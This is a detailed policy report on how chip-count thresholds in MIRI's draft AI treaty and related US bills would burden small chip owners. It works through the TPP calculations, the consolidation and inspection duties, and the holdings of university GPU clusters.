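# Compliance burden of low chip-count thresholds on universities, small firms and individuals

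## What a low chip-count threshold is and which machines reach it

A chip-count threshold is the number of AI chips above which an owner must register them with an authority or accept monitoring of their use. AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic of machine learning quickly. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw video-game images. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs suit AI because its core work is multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of these multiplications at the same time. The largest data centers hold more than 100,000 AI chips, whereas a low threshold would cover owners with a few dozen, sixteen, or even eight.

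People who want to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI have proposed low chip-count thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty. The treaty would require any hardware with more capacity than 16 H100s (NVIDIA data-center chips from 2022) to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had suggested a lower threshold, eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

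### Why count chips, and why so few

The drafters want to limit training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. They would prefer to base the limits on what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They instead use a proxy, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each one a calculation on decimal numbers). The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

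A government can find AI chips more easily than it can see a training run from outside, because the chips are expensive and specialized, few companies make them, and a frontier model needs thousands. A cap on how many operations per second an unmonitored owner's chips can perform limits how large a training run that owner can finish in a reasonable time.

The number 16 roughly follows from this reasoning. Sixteen H100s perform at most 16 × 990 trillion operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed they reach 10²² operations in a little over seven days and 10²⁴ in two years. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, and at half of peak, the rate Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the prohibited 10²⁴ run would take four years. An owner just under the line could do a good deal of modest training but would find a prohibited run impractically slow.

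With a line at 32, that run would still take two years at half speed, so speed alone does not settle the choice. Two other considerations favor a lower line. First, a developer might split a single run over several sites, each below the line, and a lower line would mean more sites to coordinate. Second, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year as algorithms improved, so the size of cluster worth watching falls by the same factor. After three years of that trend, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of one H100, less than the capacity of two current high-end gaming cards. The drafters accept that a chip threshold cannot remain workable under this trend. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try, which is one of their reasons for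 restricting AI research as well as hardware.

The threshold is also meant to be high enough that ordinary people do not break it by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many.

The 16-chip threshold is not a scientific result. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that negotiators could change their numbers. Lowering the threshold from 32 chips to 8 would make an illicit training run take four times as long. It may increase the number of people under the rule by much more, because server hardware comes in units of eight chips and many small institutions own only one or two.

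### The units: H100-equivalents and Total Processing Performance

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count would mean little. The draft converts every chip into H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 SXM, the version of the H100 for dense servers. To compare chips that work in different number formats it uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score familiar from US export controls:

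TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula includes a 2 to count both operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and a chip that processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score at either length.

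An H100 has a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840 in the 16-bit format FP16. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 16 × 15,840 = 253,440, which is the threshold.

The formula excludes sparsity, a shortcut that lets recent NVIDIA chips skip some of the work when at least two in every group of four numbers are zero. Advertised speeds often include it. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090, its top gaming card, at 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity and 4-bit numbers. Halving it to remove the sparsity and multiplying by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 6,704, or 0.42 of an H100. An owner who used the advertised figure without these corrections could badly misjudge their legal position.

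Under the draft, a covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips that totals more than 16 H100-equivalents and meets at least one of three tests: the chips are in the same place, the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or the chips work together over a network. The second test is meant for data-center cabling, since home and office internet connections are slower than that. The first test applies even if the chips aren't connected. The draft's examples of a covered cluster include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, without specifying whether they are connected.

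### How many units cross the line

The table applies the formula to machines that small owners buy. It uses commonly quoted peak speeds without sparsity, rounded, so an official count based on the makers' data sheets could differ by a unit or so.

| Chip or card | Type | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Units needed to exceed 253,440 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
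| H100 SXM | Data center | 990 | 15,840 | 1.00 | 17 |
| H200 SXM | Data center | 990 | 15,840 | 1.00 | 17 |
| B200 | Data center | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 8 |
| B300 | Data center | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 8 (5 if scored in 4-bit) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation and server | 504 | 8,064 | 0.51 | 32 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 419 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 38 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 330.3 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 48 |
| RTX 3090 | Gaming | 142 | 2,272 | 0.14 | 112 |
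| RX 580 | Gaming, widely used for mining | 6.2 (32-bit) | 198 | 0.01 | about 1,280 |

The draft covers only clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so two standard H100 servers, with eight chips each, are exactly at the threshold and are not covered. One server with eight B200s, the next generation of chip, comes to 288,000 TPP, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so buying a single server is enough to bring an unregulated laboratory under the rules.

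The B300 entry shows a gap in the draft treaty, which gives the formula without saying which number format to apply it to. The B300, the top of NVIDIA's range in 2025, is no faster than the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic but much faster in 4-bit. The threshold is therefore eight B300s if the 16-bit score counts and five if the 4-bit score does. US export rules avoid this ambiguity by using the highest score a chip achieves in any format.

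A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from the mid-2000s through 2025 and found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices took about five years to double. If both trends hold, the number of new chips that stay under the threshold halves roughly every year and a half, and the cost of reaching it halves about every two years. On that trend, a leading 2026 chip would be about seven times as fast as an H100, so three would exceed the threshold. NVIDIA planned its Rubin generation, the successor to the B200 and B300, for the second half of 2026. Sixteen H100-equivalents, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost closer to $125,000 by 2029. The drafters' assurance that individuals seldom own this much therefore reflects 2025 prices.

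Measuring chips by arithmetic speed alone also ignores memory, which has improved far more slowly. Memory size and bandwidth double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years in the same data, and a chip that calculates faster than its memory can supply numbers spends part of its time idle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters in training but judge it less important than operations per second. This simplification probably burdens owners of gaming cards most. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s score the same as sixteen H100s and hold about as much memory in total (1,216 gigabytes against 1,280), but each card has only 32 gigabytes instead of 80, which makes it harder to train a large model across them.

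### Whether gaming cards count as AI chips

The top of the table is the relevant part for universities and companies that buy data-center hardware. Whether the threshold reaches hobbyists, animation studios and cryptocurrency miners depends on whether a gaming card counts as an "AI chip", which the draft leaves unsettled.

The agreement's definition begins with chips "designed primarily for AI computations", which would leave out gaming cards. But it adds that the term may include hardware built for another purpose if it can be effectively repurposed, and it leaves the precise wording to an annex that nobody has written yet. Scher and colleagues lean toward the wider reading in their commentary. They argue that AI chips can't be clearly separated from other advanced chips, so monitoring should apply whenever the owner could configure the chips to train or run AI and their total capacity exceeds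 the threshold. Under that reading, 38 RTX 5090s in one building are a covered cluster even if the owner uses them only to render cartoons.

The draft's only technical cut-off for AI chips is that they be made at 28 nanometers or finer. The RX 580, the old mining card at the bottom of the table, meets it as a 14-nanometer chip, and a shed with 1,300 of them would arithmetically reach the threshold. It is doubtful that anyone could "effectively" repurpose a card of that age for serious AI work, but the owner would need the annex or a ruling to know whether the cards count.

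US export controls instead distinguish chips by whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centers. High-end gaming cards still fall under licensing requirements for China, but they qualify for a special exception because they were not designed or marketed for data centers. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended keeping this arrangement for now because it is very hard to write a technical definition that chip designers cannot work around. The researchers knew of no definition that was good enough, but they hoped one would eventually replace the marketing test.

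The same study suggests that gaming cards pose a risk. It reports evidence that Chinese organizations already use them for small and moderate AI jobs, and that workshops in China rebuild them with more memory or in shapes that fit a server rack. It estimates that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, rising to five times by 2035, a gap that would slow training on consumer cards but not prevent it. The researchers thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome the remaining obstacles, such as driver software and NVIDIA's license terms forbidding data-center use.

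Export officials can tolerate that gap because their concern is a foreign state assembling hundreds of thousands of cards. It matters much more with a 16-chip threshold. IAPS puts high-end consumer cards at three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar of data-center chips. If that ratio still holds, exempt gaming cards could match the draft's $500,000 cluster for between $80,000 and $170,000. A marketing test would therefore spare nearly every hobbyist and small studio but leave a cheap way around the rule. A capacity test would close that loophole by bringing those same people under the rule. The RTX PRO 6000 complicates even the marketing test, because NVIDIA sells it in a workstation edition and in a server edition for data centers. The rule could cover one owner and exempt another with nearly identical silicon.

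### The legal position in December 2026

No law in force appears to require the owner of a few dozen AI chips to register them or accept monitoring because of their number. This conclusion is provisional because it is based on federal rules and prominent bills in the United States, not a review of every state and foreign statute. Export controls use total processing performance (TPP), but they apply to shipments and transfers, so an American who buys a server and keeps it at home does not have to file periodic declarations under them.

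The pending bill closest in spirit to the draft treaty is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It focuses on software. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules, and penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who try to evade either. The summary mentions no chip count or hardware register, and its only reference to trade controls concerns international policy. The agency would monitor "frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle", which is broad enough that later regulations might cover the hardware these systems run on, but the summary sets out no such requirement.

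The bill applies to AI systems based on their abilities. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If that is right, the bill could reach a person with one gaming card and a downloaded model that has them, while an animation studio with 500 GPUs and no such model would be unaffected. A chip-count threshold would instead burden the studio and exempt the person.

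In March, Sanders had introduced another bill that does concern hardware, but in large data centers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. According to congress.wiki's summary, the bill would freeze the building and upgrading of large AI data centers, ban exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, and impose reporting and verification duties that are expected to be costly. Those duties would fall on the operators of large sites, so they would affect a university department or small company mainly if its cloud provider passed the cost on.

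## The 16-chip line in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Suppose a small company runs three H100 servers, with eight chips each, in a room at its office. The 24 chips cost roughly $750,000 at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use the same holding as an example of what their November 2025 draft covers, so the company is a fair test of what the draft would mean for a small owner.

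The draft is an agreement between states, and nearly all its duties fall on governments. Those duties would reach the company through national law. The institute cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Congress passed an act to implement that convention in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote regulations for private firms. The institute addresses chip owners directly in only a few places, mainly in Appendix D, a plan for finding chips, which requires every person or organization with a cluster above the threshold to declare it to the national authorities.

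The right-hand column of the table below is therefore partly inferred. It lists what a government would need from the company in order to keep its own promises to the Coalition Technical Body, the international agency that would run the system.

| Matter | What the state must do | What would fall on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Submit a register within 120 days with the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days | Declare its 24 chips and report changes in time for each update |
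| Location | Gather all covered clusters into declared facilities within 120 days | Give up its server room and use the chips remotely |
| Transfers | Give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and wait for approval | Tell the authorities before selling, lending or moving a chip |
| Broken chips | Count them as working until the technical body certifies their destruction | Store dead chips, and neither scrap them nor sell parts without permission |
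| Training above 10²² FLOP | Report the run in advance and obtain inspectors' approval | Hand over code, training data and an estimate of the run's size, then wait |
| Everyday use | Accept continuous on-site verification | Declare the jobs it runs, if inspectors choose that method |

### What the duties would mean in practice

Registration looks inexpensive, since listing 24 serial numbers could hardly take more than an afternoon and most quarterly updates would report no change. Neither Article V, which contains the chip rules, nor Appendix D estimates owners' costs, but the requirements in the other rows of the table would probably cost far more than registration.

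Having to move the chips is the largest change. Under Appendix D, clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents "must be consolidated" into a manageable number of secure sites. Data centers with more than 10,000 can stay where they are if the authorities can fit them with monitoring equipment. A large cloud operator would therefore be inspected in its own building, but a small company would have to give up its machine room. In their commentary on Article V, Scher and colleagues write only that moving small clusters "may be necessary". They do not consider this overly onerous, because the owner would still own the chips and cloud customers already use remote machines.

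That comparison holds for a company that sends jobs to its servers and waits for results. It is weaker for one that bought hardware to keep its data in the building, or that needs chips wired to robots or laboratory instruments. The company would also need space, power and a fast connection at someone else's site, and the draft does not settle who would pay for them. Governments would aim to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, which could separate the company's GPUs from the ordinary servers that feed them data. The drafters concede that this is not strictly necessary and might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

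Appendix D allows governments to compensate chip owners but doesn't require it. Governments "may" buy chips outright, or leave them under the owner's control in a monitored facility and add inducements such as subsidized electricity. They may also buy broken chips at a reduced price. The appendix sets no price for working chips and no date for valuing them, which matters because chips age quickly and the agreement would disrupt their resale market. For the United States, it suggests a firmer basis for compensation, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. The clause would help a company whose servers the government took, but it is less clear what it would do for a company that still owns its servers and can no longer choose where to keep them.

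Repairs would take longer. If one of the 24 chips fails, sending it back to the manufacturer is a transfer, so the company would presumably have to wait out the notice period and get approval. Article VI gives transfers within the coalition a presumption of approval, so the main burden is delay. If a whole server burns out, the company has 16 working chips, which is the limit and would normally put it outside the rules. But the company would stay covered until officials certified the destruction of the other eight.

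The training rules might affect the company's daily work more than any of this. At the speed the drafters assume, 24 H100s perform 10²² operations in under five days. Any longer run would need advance approval, even if the company is only fine-tuning an existing model (training it further for a particular use). The company would have to submit all its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either country's inspectors could refuse.

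*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, granted approval by default if the international agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period. The November draft has no default approval and no deadline for a response. It lets the technical body make exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, where a small firm might benefit from a presumption of approval. For models that predate the agreement, it bans fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, which the company's servers would reach in seven weeks.

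These rules apply to training runs on clusters of any size. One eight-chip server reaches 10²² FLOP in about 15 days, and its owner would then have to invite inspectors to a site that the draft does not otherwise regulate.

For everyday monitoring, inspectors could choose among cameras, power and heat measurements, being on site themselves, and rerunning the company's declared jobs. They could also cap the speed of the chips or of the links between them. If the technical body decided it could not verify what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off. The draft allows methods to vary with how sensitive a site is for national security and how likely it is to be used for AI. It has no lighter rules specifically for small holders.

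### Why the drafters chose 16

Scher and colleagues justify the number mainly by how long a training run would take:

days = FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

The figure 9.9 × 10¹⁴ is the number of operations per second they expect from one H100 in real training, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. That rate equals the chip's peak 16-bit speed, so sixteen H100s still need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. 16-bit training at the same efficiency would take twice as long.

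They also think that whatever 16 chips can train in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, provided that the agreement's restrictions on AI research hold. They cite the price of the chips, which keeps out most individuals, and the difficulty of enforcing a lower limit. Finding a data center with 100,000 chips is easy, and finding one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

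Appendix D shows how these considerations change with cluster size. The table below reproduces its main rows for domestic enforcement. "Strong" means the drafters rate a method very useful, and "weak" means they rate it somewhat useful but unreliable.

| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to 10²² FLOP | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 116.9 |
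| Days to 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 116.9 | 730.7 | 11,691 |
| Target for registering clusters | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 | Never |
| Mandatory reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | – |
| Supply chain tracking | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | – |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | – |
| Satellite and aerial surveillance | Strong | Strong | Weak | – | – | – |
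| Storage and compensation programs | – | – | Weak | Strong | Strong | – |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | Strong | Strong | – |
| Black market monitoring | – | – | Weak | Strong | Strong | – |

A government can find a cluster of 100,000 chips even if the owner doesn't cooperate. The company's 24 chips draw about 17 kilowatts, at the 700 watts per H100 that the drafters cite, which is too little for a satellite to detect. Near the threshold, the strong methods are mandatory reporting and payment, which work on owners willing to comply, and black-market surveillance and undercover officers posing as buyers or sellers, which work on people trading illegally.

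An owner who bought chips lawfully and keeps quiet about them fits neither group. To find such an owner, the authorities would have to rely on sales records, tips and inspections, all of which the drafters rate as weak at this size. The drafters expect records of academic hardware purchases to be readily available, so universities would have little chance to keep quiet. Much of the practical burden would therefore fall on institutions that keep good records and obey the law.

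### When small clusters would have to register

The draft is inconsistent about the company's deadline. Article V gives governments 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster. Under Appendix D, all owners report on the first day and the authorities should have every report by day 100, but clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents are scheduled for registration only by the second year.

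These dates are consistent if the owner's duty starts at once and the state then has two years to find owners who did not come forward. Even on that reading, the state would break its own 120-day promise. There would also be a security gap, because a hidden cluster of 24 H100s could complete a prohibited run in 16 months, and a cluster of 100 could do so in about four months.

Scher and colleagues start with the largest clusters because those hold most of the chips. They fitted a statistical distribution to data on existing AI supercomputers and found that the authorities would register most chips quickly, but most clusters would take much longer. Small owners would account for most of the registrations but a small share of the computing power. This is a good argument for writing the longer period into Article V as well. The drafters consider staged deadlines in their commentary, but warn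 that states could use the extra time to hide chips.

A delay might even spare some small owners from having to move their chips. The institute wants chips in central facilities because a determined owner could defeat any monitoring mechanism on today's chips. It cites an estimate that developing secure mechanisms would take two to five years, and hopes that retrofitting existing chips would take another one to two. If that is right, a company that registered in the second year might ship its servers to a monitored facility only a few years before inspectors could check them remotely.

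### Which chips count together

The draft contains several provisions to stop the company from avoiding the 16-chip line by dividing its servers, but these also apply to people who are not trying to avoid it.

Article II treats "physically co-located" chips as one cluster without mentioning who owns them, and its example of three servers suggests that one building counts as one place. Three startups that each keep an eight-chip server in a shared office building could therefore form a 24-chip cluster, although each owns only half the permitted number and may not know what its neighbors have. The operator of a commercial data center could report for all its customers, but an office landlord has no such role, and the draft does not specify who would have to report the startups' chips.

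The 25-gigabit test is meant to spare home and office connections, but it adds up the links between all the machines. Twenty-six desktop computers with ordinary one-gigabit ports could therefore exceed it, depending on how inspectors add up the links. Computers in the same room already count together, so the bandwidth test matters mostly for places such as campuses, where fast fiber could make chips in two buildings count as one cluster.

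Chips also count together if they are "networked to perform workloads together", at any connection speed. If forty hobbyists in different cities each lent one RTX 5090 to a shared training project, the project would have almost 17 H100-equivalents. It would be a covered cluster if gaming cards count as AI chips, even though each person's card is equivalent to less than half an H100. The draft does not specify how such a group would move its hardware to a monitored facility, and the project would presumably have to shut down.

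The anti-splitting clause in Article V bars states from acting to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign" chips to evade consolidation or to take a set of chips out of the definition. Owners of smaller sets may not rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Moving one server to a warehouse would clearly not free the company from the rules. Selling one, which would leave the company with 16 chips, is harder to judge. If the company sold the server to get below the line, the sale would look like the kind of reassignment the clause forbids. A national law would have to distinguish evasion from a sale by a firm that no longer needs a third server or finds that the rules make it too expensive to keep.

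### The claim of limited impact on hobbyists and consumers

Scher and colleagues write that the threshold has "limited impact on hobbyists and consumers". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the threshold at 16 and describes it as excluding "most household and personal use". It puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an individual would need 48 to 160 ordinary PCs to reach the threshold. The claim of limited impact is sound as a description of who would have to register at today's prices.

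The agreement would still affect people well below the 16-chip line. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, which the drafters' commentary applies to sales above one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 5090s exceed that, so a hobbyist's order could end up in official records even though the buyer has nothing to register. The notice rule may cover even smaller transfers, since Article V applies it to "any planned transfer of AI chips" and sets no minimum. The drafters probably did not mean to include the sale of a single used card. In the commentary, they say they decided against formally registering and tracking every loose chip, partly because they expect few to be unaccounted for once governments have cataloged the clusters. Article V would need an explicit minimum to match that intention.

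The drafters offer no similar reassurance to universities or small firms, and in Appendix D, supply-chain investigators turn to AI startups and research organizations by about day 100.

### The dispute over eight GPUs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit at eight of the best chips of 2024, which would make it "illegal to have nine GPUs that powerful in your garage" without international monitoring. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book's policy remedies "draconian". In a footnote to their earlier treaty draft, the MIRI researchers explain that 16 chips is twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" and likely to remain safe for some time. In doubling it, they assume that the book meant chips as fast as the H100. But NVIDIA also announced the B200 in 2024, and eight of those exceed the threshold of 16 H100s.

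The eight-GPU threshold in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became contentious after the philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book on X. MacAskill objected to its demand that governments outlaw the race to develop AI, saying a ban was extremely unlikely and could be harmful if done badly. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested that MacAskill had in mind crude tools "like banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs". A defender of the book called this a straw man, saying that monitoring might begin at eight GPUs but the book does not forbid anyone to own more. MacAskill later told Bensinger that he had worded his sentence on compute governance poorly and did not think government monitoring of computing power was a bad idea.

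The defender is right about what the book proposes, but for a small owner the November draft narrows the difference between monitoring and a ban. Someone with 17 H100s in a garage could not keep them there, but could still own them and use them over the internet.

Other commenters on Bensinger's post argued about whom the rule would affect. The book's online appendix had described AI chips as tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than standard computers with "consumer CPUs". One commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison, because the rule would affect owners of consumer graphics cards (GPUs) first. A contributor to the appendix partly agreed, guessing that an H100 was 3 to 300 times better than most laptops at AI tasks and probably less than 10 times better than a top consumer GPU. The contributor expected the treaty to control the desktop GPUs that NVIDIA markets for AI.

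The contributor thought it "not so bad" if governments had to ban the best consumer GPUs, but thought banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The contributor held these views tentatively and wanted to leave the definition of an AI chip to the technical body. Still, these views suggest that at least one person close to the proposal would accept burdens on owners of high-end gaming cards, which the phrase "limited impact on hobbyists" does not convey.

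### Moving the line down to 8 or up to 64

Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to return to eight chips. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can change it immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it by consensus.

If the limit were eight chips, the rules would cover the owner of two H100 servers but not the owner of one, who would be exactly at the limit. The 120 days for compliance run from the agreement's entry into force, so an owner caught by a later change would have no stated period to comply. That owner might have to register its servers, and perhaps prepare to ship them, under an order that could expire within the month. Anyone buying hardware to last several years would have a reason to stay below eight chips or to rent.

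One reader of the draft argued for raising the line to about 64 H100s. The reader noted that the largest training runs of the time, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, had not caused a catastrophe, and that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match one. If the aim is for an unmonitored owner to need 50 years for such a run, the reader argued, 64 chips would be slow enough even with better algorithms that reduce the work tenfold. Another reader added that a cluster of 16 lacks the memory for a frontier run in any case.

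A member of the MIRI team replied that the disagreement came largely from the choice of target, 10²⁴ FLOP or 5 × 10²⁶, and recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of each chip. That correction alone would reduce the reader's answer to 32. On the choice of target, the team member cited MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which argues for conservative limits because it is uncertain which scale is dangerous and because algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect.

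The reader's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small. Better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed threefold each year. At that rate, they would use up the allowance in a little over two years, although restrictions on research might slow progress.

With 64 H100s, a training run that reaches the draft agreement's ceiling could finish in six months, compared with two years on 16. Raising the line to 64 would exempt the company with 24 chips and anyone else with up to eight H100 servers or three B200 servers. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be, which changes as algorithms improve.

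## University clusters

Universities are more likely than most small owners to hold more than 16 H100-equivalents. Few academics use that much at once, but most use a cluster, a group of servers on a fast network, which a department or a whole campus shares. A chip-count threshold applies to the cluster as a whole. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, from the earlier version of the treaty, was meant to include such machines and gives "every supercomputer" as an example.

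### Chip counts on large and small campuses

The University of Texas says it has the most AI computing power in academia. UT Austin News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* reported in November 2025 that the university had more than 5,000 advanced NVIDIA GPUs. Most are in Horizon, a supercomputer that the National Science Foundation is funding for researchers across the country. The Texas Advanced Computing Center runs Horizon, and its *Opening The Future of Science* reported in July 2026 that the machine's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs were operational. At the B200's rating, they are equivalent to about 9,000 H100s, more than 500 times the threshold.

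Other large campus systems are much smaller but still far above the threshold. The Texas A&M System spent $45 million on VISION, which has 760 H200s and serves 12 universities and eight state agencies. Stanford's main AI cluster, Marlowe, has 248 H100s in 31 servers, according to *About Marlowe*, a page from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 50 leading American institutions. It includes only installations with at least 100 GPUs or a peak speed of 100 trillion operations a second, so it describes the well-equipped end of the sector. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025) reports figures collected in October 2024 from eight universities and the national science agency. The universities had between 38 and 490 GPUs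 each. Neither survey covers small colleges, and nobody appears to have published a census of their chips.

The table converts some of these holdings, and two others, into approximate H100-equivalents.

| University and system | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Horizon | 4,000 Blackwell GPUs | 9,000 |
| Texas A&M, VISION | 760 H200 | 760 |
| Florida, HiPerGator AI | 1,120 A100 | 350 |
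| Stanford, Marlowe | 248 H100 | 248 |
| An academic AI cluster in early 2026 | 756 GPUs of six kinds | 190 to 260 |
| Melbourne, Spartan | 408, mostly A100 | 170 |
| Adelaide, Phoenix | 200 A100 | 63 |
| Memphis, iTiger | 8 H100 and 80 workstation cards | 33 |
| Sydney, Artemis | 108 V100 | 14 |
| Western Australia, Kaya | 38 of four kinds | 12 at most |

Sydney's 108 chips fall below the threshold because they are V100s, a 2017 model with about an eighth of an H100's speed. If Sydney replaced them all with one server of eight B200s, it would have to register despite owning 100 fewer chips. Universities that can afford to renew their hardware would therefore come under the rule before those that can't.

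For a smaller university such as Memphis, the definition of an AI chip can determine whether its cluster exceeds the limit. iTiger's *Equipment And Resources* lists eight H100s, 40 RTX 6000 Ada cards and 40 RTX 5000 Ada cards. NVIDIA sells the RTX cards for workstations. The cluster has twice the permitted capacity if those cards count as AI chips and half if they don't.

Security is a good reason to cover the larger systems. In February 2026 a Stanford team trained a model on 192 of Marlowe's chips for 24 hours and, according to Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates*, achieved 45% of their theoretical speed. At that rate, all 248 chips could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half months. VISION could do it in about five weeks. Exempting every university would leave such machines unmonitored, although Marlowe's owner has little reason to hide it and publishes its size.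 The security argument is much weaker for a cluster like the one in Memphis, which would need more than two years for the same run.

### The researcher and the institution that would register

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers about the computing power they could use. Fifty researchers from 35 institutions responded, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use 8 to 16. The GPUs they named most often were the RTX 3090, the A6000 and the A100.

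Four of these chips equal 0.6 to 1.3 H100s, depending on the model, and 16 A100s equal five. On these figures, a typical academic researcher would be well below a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, or even eight.

The survey can't show how many universities a low threshold would cover, because Khandelwal and colleagues asked what each person or project could use, not for laboratory or department totals. One Swiss respondent expected a national program to provide 10,000 H100s for all Swiss universities. A professor at an American liberal arts college said the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. The sample is also small, and it is self-selected because the researchers recruited through social media, academic Slack channels and word of mouth.

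In practice, the university would be responsible for registration. Under US grant rules, equipment that a professor buys with federal money normally belongs to the university, which would have to report it even if the professor keeps it in a laboratory and decides who may use it. Most researchers would never fill in a form, but the rule would still affect them when the university moved a machine, asked what a job was for or made them wait for approval.

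The draft would most affect researchers who train large models. Stanford lets a team reserve most of Marlowe for a "hero run". In September 2026, one team booked up to 192 H100s for a week to train a model of a living cell. At 45% of peak speed, a full week of training would use about 5 × 10²² FLOP, five times the level at which the draft requires advance approval. Stanford had announced its first such run two weeks before the start date. The draft sets no deadline for inspectors to respond, so a team could lose its slot while waiting for approval.

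### A borderline case: DHinfra.at in Austria

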